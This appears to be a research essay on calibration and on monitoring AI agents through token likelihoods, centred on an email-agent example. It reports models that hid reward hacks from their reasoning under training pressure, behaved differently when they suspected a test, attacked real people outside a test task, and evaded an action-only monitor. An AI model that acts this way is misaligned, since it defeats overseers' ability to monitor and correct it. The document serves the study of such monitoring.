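Written reasoning can make a model look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how confidence is measured. Once the model has reasoned, the answer's tokens usually have a high probability, whether or not the reasoning was sound. In contrast, the share of separate chains of thought that agree on an answer can understate how often that answer is right. If 60% of the chains reach the right answer on nearly every problem, the most common answer is nearly always right, but its share is only 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues found this underconfidence in pretrained models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems.

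Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones. A correction fitted to the easy problems could therefore make the models even more overconfident on the hard ones.

Stronger models haven't outgrown overconfidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts explained how the answers would be scored and allowed the models to decline. For a threshold t, the scoring is equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is c, answering earns

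c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when c is greater than t. A model should therefore answer only when it is more than 75% sure if a mistake costs 3 points, and more than 90% sure if a mistake costs 9. At both penalties, all four models scored below zero. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give were right in the first case, and fewer than 90% in the second. They would have done better to decline every question.

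Agreement between samples still gave some information about whether an answer was right. When each model answered twice and declined if the two answers were inconsistent, its score improved at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.17. Without a penalty in the prompt, the same check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. All four models have since been superseded, but developers who judge models by accuracy alone still create an incentive to answer rather than decline.

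### Rewarding honest confidence

If a reward for correct answers doesn't produce calibration, developers can reward calibration too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and then a confidence q, and used the reward

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the best q is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, along with an honest confidence.

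Some proper scoring rules would give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. If log loss replaced the squared error, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would get an average reward of −0.07, even if the model stated its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would get 0. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic score to train stated confidence, which is safe as long as the same reward can't change which answer the model gives.

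Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets. In the table, "stated" means the confidence the model wrote.

| Training and measure | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
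|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the correctness reward was right on 63.0% of HotpotQA questions. Together with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, this suggests that its stated confidence was close to 100% on every question. Its ECE was lower than the untrained model's only because it gave more right answers. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other question sets the ECE was still 0.21, so an auditor couldn't have treated the stated confidence there as the probability of a right answer.

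The probabilities of the answer's tokens were far too high, so their ECE was poor, but they had the best AUROC in the table on HotpotQA. For finding the most doubtful answers to those questions, they would have worked slightly better than the confidence of the model trained to be calibrated. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model's confidence was clearly better.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the training updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. This doesn't necessarily contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which describes the best possible outcome and not how training reaches it. The 2026 method separates the two kinds of update. In mathematics and coding, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training and produced better calibration than the alternatives.

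Another obstacle is that a model may start with a narrow range of stated confidences. If it nearly always writes "95%", it will rarely write "40%", and reinforcement learning can't reward a number that the model never writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this problem and first trains the model to use a wider range, with targets based on the model's own repeated attempts. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) computes the confidence with a trained readout instead of sampling a number. The readout can learn directly from the size of each error.

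### Agents judging their own runs

An agent's confidence in each step is weak evidence of whether the whole run will succeed. Small risks add up over many steps, and some mistakes don't matter while others cause further mistakes. A monitor therefore needs an estimate of how likely the run is to succeed overall.

Untrained agents have been bad at estimating how often they are right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had agents estimate the chance that a run had succeeded on each of 100 difficult coding tasks. The table shows their average estimates after the run.

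| Model family | Estimated success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini | 77% | 22% |
| Claude | 61% | 27% |

Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs gave at least a 0.7 chance of success. A developer who had a person review only the runs with estimates below 0.7 would therefore have missed most of the failures. Giving the reviewing agent adversarial prompts reduced the share of failures with estimates of at least 0.7 from 72% to 45%. Asking Gemini for an estimate before the run was of little use, because its estimates averaged 0.99.

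*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search and other tools that retrieve noisy evidence systematically make agents overconfident. For example, an email agent that looks up a supplier and finds the wrong company might become more certain of a wrong answer than if it hadn't searched.

Training on outcomes helps a model's stated confidence predict success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used recorded runs of a Qwen2.5-7B agent in two text-based worlds and a simulated online shop, and scored the confidence stated at each step against the run's eventual result with a proper scoring rule. The AUROC for predicting success rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence came from successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step.

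Most of this gain came from recognizing difficult tasks. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence predicted which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task. This confidence could help decide at the start which tasks to give to a person, but it would be less useful for noticing that a run has gone wrong halfway through.

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses likelihoods more directly. It predicts success from the agent's token-level confidence over the whole run instead of asking the agent. The signals it uses include the agent's uncertainty in the early steps and how stable its confidence is. This captures information that a single average would lose, but it requires log-probabilities and example runs with known results.

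### Sending doubtful answers to a person

The natural use of confidence is to decide which answers need review. In the ten-answer example, if a person reviewed the five answers with a confidence of 0.6, the other five would be 80% accurate, compared with 60% for all ten.

How well calibrated the confidence must be depends on the rule for deciding what to check. If the office manager has time to check 50 messages a day, the agent can send the 50 with the lowest confidence, and only the ranking matters. A rule based on costs needs accurate probabilities. Suppose that checking a deletion costs $1 and a wrong deletion costs $50. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%, which means whenever the confidence is below 0.98. If the agent has a confidence of 0.99 in deletions that are right only 80% of the time, none of them are checked, and the expected loss is $10 per deletion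 instead of the $0.50 that the confidence implies.

Calibration is measured against a particular outcome, which in nearly all these studies is a correct answer or a completed task. Suppose the email agent deletes the supplier's complaint to tidy the inbox. It could be 99% confident that the inbox will be tidy afterward, and right 99% of the time. Better calibration wouldn't reveal the harm, because the agent's confidence already matches how often the inbox ends up tidy. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy doesn't address models that are confidently wrong because their training systematically produced dangerous behavior, or models that systematically mislead the user.

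A developer could instead ask for the probability that the manager would object to the deletion, and check such estimates against managers' real objections. This probability would be more relevant, but checking it requires examples of the harm, and the agent might not act on it. In tests by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, models often judged a tool call forbidden and still preferred it.

Good calibration on average can also hide bad calibration on the decisions that matter most. Suppose the agent has a confidence of 0.95 in each of 10,000 decisions to delete a message. It is right about 95.5% of the time on the 9,900 routine messages but only 45% of the time on 100 messages related to a lawsuit, 55 of which the company must keep. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so its ECE is practically zero, even though it wrongly deletes those 55 messages. To find the problem, the developer would have to score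 the lawsuit messages separately, which requires knowing in advance that they are different.

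## Whether behavior can come apart from what the likelihoods suggest

Even if the email agent is wrong about which messages the company must keep, it can't delete them more often than its own probabilities allow. If a monitor measures a probability of 0.0474 for the delete token, the agent will pick that token in about 4.74% of runs with the same context and sampling procedure. The sampler draws from the distribution that the monitor measured, and the model can't change the result afterward. If the agent picked the delete token twice as often over many reruns, the monitor must have measured the wrong context or used the wrong software, because the model can't make the measured probability differ from the one used for sampling.

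Behavior can therefore differ from what the likelihoods suggest only if the measurement differs from the run in some way, or if someone has taken a probability to mean more than the chance of an output, and both happen often.

### Sampling settings

Developers don't always run a model at the settings a monitor used to measure it. Dividing the logits by a temperature T is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. This adjustment matters most for rare actions. The table shows the chance of sampling a harmful token that has a single strong competitor.

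| Measured at temperature 1 | Served at 0.7 | Served at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.74% | 1.36% | 9.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 370 million | 1 in 41,000 |

At temperature 1.3, an agent would take an action measured as one in a million at temperature 1 about 24 times as often. A monitor can correct for this exactly if it has the full logits, but not if it has only the log-probability of a whole tool call, because the rescaling depends on the competing tokens at each position.

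*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a top-p cut-off makes a token's reported probability differ from the probability with which it was sampled, and recommends having the sampler report the distribution it drew from. With a cut-off of 0.9, the email agent's delete token would then have a reported probability of zero, which is correct while the cut-off stays in place. The developer would need to know the original probability of 0.0474 before removing the cut-off, so a good monitor would record both numbers.

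The software around the model can also change how likely an action is. Some agents generate several candidate actions and let another program pick one. If the email agent proposed four actions for message 417, at least one would start with the delete token about 18% of the time. If the other program always picked deletion when it was available, the chance of deletion would rise from 4.74% to about 18%, even though every candidate came from the measured distribution.

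### Same weights, different probabilities

Two programs can compute different probabilities from the same model, even with identical settings. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a machine kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101. A language model performs a vast number of additions for each token, and their order can depend on the chip, the software and the other requests the chip is handling. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can therefore produce different text when it runs alone than in a batch with others, even at temperature zero. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) lists other causes, such as the compressed number formats that some serving software uses to save memory.

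*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) models all of this as a small error of at most ε in each logit. In the worst case, one token's logit goes up by ε while the others go down by ε, so a token's probability can change by a factor of at most e^(2ε). If ε is 0.05, that factor is about 1.1. A probability of 0.5 could rise to 0.525, and one in a million could rise to 1.1 in a million.

Measurements roughly agree with this. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same questions repeatedly through four open models while changing the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, and those near 0 or 1 varied much less. This mostly helps someone estimating the rate of a rare action, because a tiny probability stays tiny, though it may still change by as large a factor as a probability of 0.3 does.

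The log-probability of an individual token can differ between programs by much more than the average. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared log-probabilities from a program that generates text with those from a program that trains models, using the same weights. The average difference was small, but the largest was close to 1, which means the two probabilities differed by a factor of nearly 2.7. In one response from Qwen3-8B, the most probable continuation of "The problem states" was "that" in the generation program and a colon with a line break in the training program.

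At temperature zero, the agent always chooses the option with the highest logit, even when two options are nearly tied. If the measuring software gives archiving a logit of 5.01 and deleting a logit of 5.00, but the serving software reverses the two values, the monitor will predict that the agent always archives the message when it will in fact always delete it.

Small errors can also add up over a long run, as small differences between two models do in importance sampling. Errors of about 0.01 per token add up to only about 0.3 over 1,000 tokens if their signs are random, but to about 10 if they all have the same sign. So anyone comparing a trained model with its starting point over a whole run, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues did, needs to score both models with the same software.

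In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the higher precision of 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the variation across 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, but it takes more memory. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a less demanding remedy in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. They recomputed only the model's last layer in 32 bits, and only when the top two tokens were close. On one type of chip, this raised the share of outputs that were identical under two 16-bit formats by 22 to 36 percentage points. The benefit disappeared when the chip handled eight or more requests at once, as a busy service would.

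The simplest way to avoid rounding differences is to record log-probabilities from the serving software during the run instead of recomputing them later. This record covers only the actions the agent took and any alternatives the software reported. I expect rounding to matter little when an agent's probability of deletion is 0.9 or 0.0001, and to cause errors mainly when two options are almost equally likely or when many log-probabilities are added together.

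### When the model recognizes a test

Behavior can differ more from what the likelihoods suggest if the monitor measures them in one context and the agent acts in another. Jaipersaud and Creager's model chose harm at a different rate when only the answer format changed, from a choice between two letters to a tool call. A forced choice is also unlike ordinary work, so a model might infer that it is being tested.

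Recent models often consider that they might be being tested or monitored. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning once told that a monitor was watching.

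Considering a possibility isn't the same as believing it, and a model that believes it is in a test may still behave as usual. But if suspicion does change behavior, the effect on a measurement can be large. Let s be the share of runs in which the email agent suspects a test. Its overall chance of deleting a message it should keep is

P(delete) = s × P(delete | suspects) + (1 − s) × P(delete | doesn't suspect).

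Suppose an agent's probability of deletion is 0.001 when it suspects a test and 0.2 when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its average probability of deletion in those runs is 0.009. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real runs, the average there is 0.19, about 21 times higher. Each likelihood is accurate for its own context, but the average over test contexts doesn't apply to real ones.

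The published evidence doesn't show how large this effect is for current models. According to the safety documentation for Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal states concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts. The share was 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In AISI's tests, neither of two earlier Claude models tried to sabotage safety research unprompted, but AISI couldn't rule out that they were behaving differently because they knew it was a test.

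A model's answer to a direct question can also differ from what it does during a task. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the task during an AISI cybersecurity test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. The study used written answers, but comparing likelihoods in a forced choice could fail in the same way because it also depends on a question that the agent never encounters during its tasks.

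An agent can notice methods that ask it a question, insert an answer, cut its reasoning short or build an artificial scenario. Recording the likelihoods of the agent's own actions adds no text to the context, so the agent has nothing to notice. A developer can do this for the tool calls in every real run, although by the time a call is recorded, the agent may be about to do damage.

Before release, the alternative is to make tests harder to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested models as research assistants in a simulated AI lab and examined whether they could tell evaluation from deployment. A research digest, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of april 2026*, reports on an AISI test environment that imitates a coding tool. Models asked to tell its transcripts from records of real use did little better than chance. The digest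 infers that any remaining suspicion comes from the task rather than the environment. That would be harder to fix, since an opportunity to sabotage safety research may look suspicious however realistic the software is.

### Training against the readout

Training a model to improve a readout that seems to predict bad behavior may not improve the behavior.

The clearest recent example is a training run that put direct pressure on a model's chain of thought, described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less common, but the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

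The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If that measure tracks the number of hacks, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while a monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to mention fewer of its hacks in the first run.

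This case is only an analogy, because no one trained against a likelihood in it. How well it carries over depends on which likelihood the developer trains against. If the developer penalizes the probability that the email agent picks the answer letter that stands for deletion in a forced-choice question, training can reduce the penalty by changing how the model answers questions of that form, without changing what it does with an inbox. In the study by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, pushing a model's judgment toward BLOCK hardly changed its choice of action, which suggests that a model's answers and its actions can change separately.

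A penalty on the probability of the delete call itself, measured in real inboxes, is much harder to reduce without changing the agent's behavior, because that probability is the chance that the agent makes the call. The measured probability can still differ from the chance of deletion, though, because different strings can carry out the same action. In the first example, the total probability of destroying message 417 was 0.051, with 0.038 for the plain call, 0.009 for the call with quotation marks and 0.004 for moving the message to a trash folder. If training drives the plain call's probability to zero and that 0.038 spreads over all the other strings in proportion to their probabilities, the chance of destruction falls to 0.0135. If it all moves to the trash folder string, the chance is still 0.051. In both cases, a readout that checks only the plain call falls to zero.

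Rounding errors can cause a related failure even without a monitor. Reinforcement learning often generates text with one program and updates the model with another. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* argues that the updates can exploit numerical quirks of the training program, improving the probabilities it computes without improving the text the other program generates. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of the tokens' log-probabilities moved in the opposite direction from what the reward called for, compared with none when the software was exactly matched.

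Choosing between models by their readouts has a milder version of the same effect. If ten versions of the email agent are all equally likely to delete a complaint, and the readout's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-probability, the version with the lowest reading will typically look less than half as risky as it is. A developer who chooses that version is selecting it for its error, so its next measurement will probably be higher.

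Training can also unintentionally change what a readout means. Jaipersaud and Creager fitted a line relating a model's answers on bare questions to its answers in a scenario, and that line holds only for the model they fitted it to. After more training, the same margin might correspond to a different rate of harm, just as the same confidence can correspond to a different accuracy after post-training. A developer who keeps an old alarm threshold for a new model is assuming that the relationship between margin and harm has not changed.

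### Whether a model knows its own probabilities

Deliberately manipulating a readout might be easier for a model that had information about its own probabilities. A language model has no direct access to them, because the last layer outputs the logits and only the sampled token is fed back in. The temperature and the cut-offs are applied after that layer, so the model has no representation of them unless the prompt states them. However, when the model processes later tokens, it can use many of the activations it computed for earlier ones, and these may contain information about what it was likely to write.

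Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported an early positive result in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would pick the riskier of two options. They also trained a second model to predict the first model's behavior from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate and better calibrated than the second's. When further training changed the first model's behavior, its predictions shifted toward the new behavior, which suggests that it was using more than a memorized description of itself. The result was limited to simple tasks with short answers and depended on training the model to predict itself.

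In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) came closer to testing whether models know their own likelihoods. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which word was more likely to come next, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences and words. A model's answers often agreed with its own probabilities, but they agreed just as well with those of very similar models, so the agreement probably came from knowledge of English that the models shared.

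That comparison is important because a model can say true things about itself without any special access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song et al., 2025) proposes that introspection should count only if it is more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes as little computation. In the paper's test case, a model can infer from a wild piece of its own writing that its sampling temperature is high, but any other reader could do the same.

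Later work on activations has been somewhat more favorable. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) put an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said it was an accident, but it more often accepted the word as intended when Lindsey had first added a representation of that word to its earlier activations. The model seems to have checked the word against some trace of what it had been about to write, which is a rough form of knowing that the word was improbable. This ability was unreliable, and in a related test the best models noticed a concept planted in their activations only about a fifth of the time.

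Models seem to have some crude information about what they were going to write, but there is little evidence that they can report the probability of writing it. A model that estimated its chance of deleting something as "low" might be right, but a monitor with access to the logits wouldn't need its estimate.

### Whether a model can control them

A model can change its probabilities without knowing what they are. If the email agent concludes in its reasoning that it must not delete complaints, the probability of deletion falls. To control its probabilities deliberately, a model would have to give one impression when measured and behave differently at work. It would only need to recognize when someone is measuring it. It could then give that impression through its ordinary choice of what to write, without any insight into its logits.

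凤凰网's article reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggled to do this for tens of thousands of words. The finding covers only explicit instructions, and AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. Cheng adds that one older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher at controlling its reasoning in this way than any current model, but nobody knew this at the time of its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

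Some evidence also suggests that models can control the probabilities of their actions. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that recent models, when told to take an action only rarely, could come close to the requested rate. In AISI's simulations, recent models evaded an action-only monitor more often than earlier models did. Researchers asked the models to try in both cases, so neither result shows that a model would do this on its own.

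### Likelihoods compared with words

The best argument for using likelihoods is that a model can't misreport them without changing its behavior. The email agent can write that it would never delete a complaint and then delete one, because the statement and the act are separate outputs. But if it lowers the probability of deletion in a given inbox, it will delete less often there. A model that lowered the probability of every harmful action, in every context where it might act, would no longer be harmful.

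This advantage should grow if written reasoning becomes less informative, which may already be happening. According to an article by 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, in tests where models could not write out their working. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do more of its thinking without writing can also do more planning that way, but the resulting change in its actions would still affect the likelihoods of those actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

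But this argument applies only to the raw likelihood in the context where it was measured. Nearly every use of that likelihood extrapolates from it, such as from a question to a task, from a simulated inbox to a real one, or from one string to all the strings with the same effect. Training can change whether those extrapolations hold. A monitor that uses the likelihoods of two answer letters to infer that a model prefers not to cause harm relies on evidence that training can change almost as easily as a written promise from the model.

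I think likelihoods are therefore a better guide to a model's behavior than self-reports when measured on real actions in real contexts, but not much better when measured by asking the model a question.

### Checks that would expose a gap

Counting an agent's real actions can test whether sampling or software makes its behavior differ from the monitor's probabilities. For each real decision, the monitor records the probability that the agent will take a certain action, after any reasoning and with the serving settings applied. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of such actions. For 10,000 decisions with an average probability of 0.003, the expected number would be 30, with a standard deviation of at most 5.5. If the agent took the action 60 times, the monitor would be measuring the wrong distribution. The first things to check would be the temperature, the number format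 and any instructions missing from the monitor's copy of the context. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) shows how to isolate differences caused by the software. It generated responses at temperature 1 with no cut-off, then scored the same text in both the training and inference programs, whose probabilities should have been identical.

To find out whether a test changes behavior, the monitor can score the same harmful call with and without a hint that the situation is artificial:

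ln P(call | hint) − ln P(call | no hint).

If the hint lowers the probability from 0.05 to 0.005, the difference in log-probability is −2.3. This would give the direction and size that cheema found missing, without waiting for the agent to misbehave. The comparison works best on contexts taken from real use. In an obviously artificial scenario, the agent may already be so suspicious that one more hint has no effect, and a result near zero would be falsely reassuring. If the agent reasons before it acts, the monitor has to average over fresh chains of thought both with and without the hint.

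A similar comparison can test a readout based on questions. For each inbox from real use, the monitor scores the delete call directly, then adds the question and scores the two answer letters. Across many inboxes, the two methods should at least rank the decisions in the same order. If the rankings matched before a round of training but not after it, the training has probably changed how the model answers the question.

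Google's comparison of two runs could be adapted to check whether training against a readout changes the model's behavior or only the readout. A developer could train two copies of the email agent identically, except for a penalty on the readout in one, and compare how often each deletes messages it should keep. If the readout improves only in the penalized copy and both copies delete these messages at the same rate, the penalty has changed the readout but not the behavior. A second readout, used neither in training nor in choosing between versions, would give an earlier warning, because it should improve along with the first if the model has really changed. The second readout must differ enough from the first, since two forced choices with slightly different wording would probably improve together even if the agent still deleted complaints.
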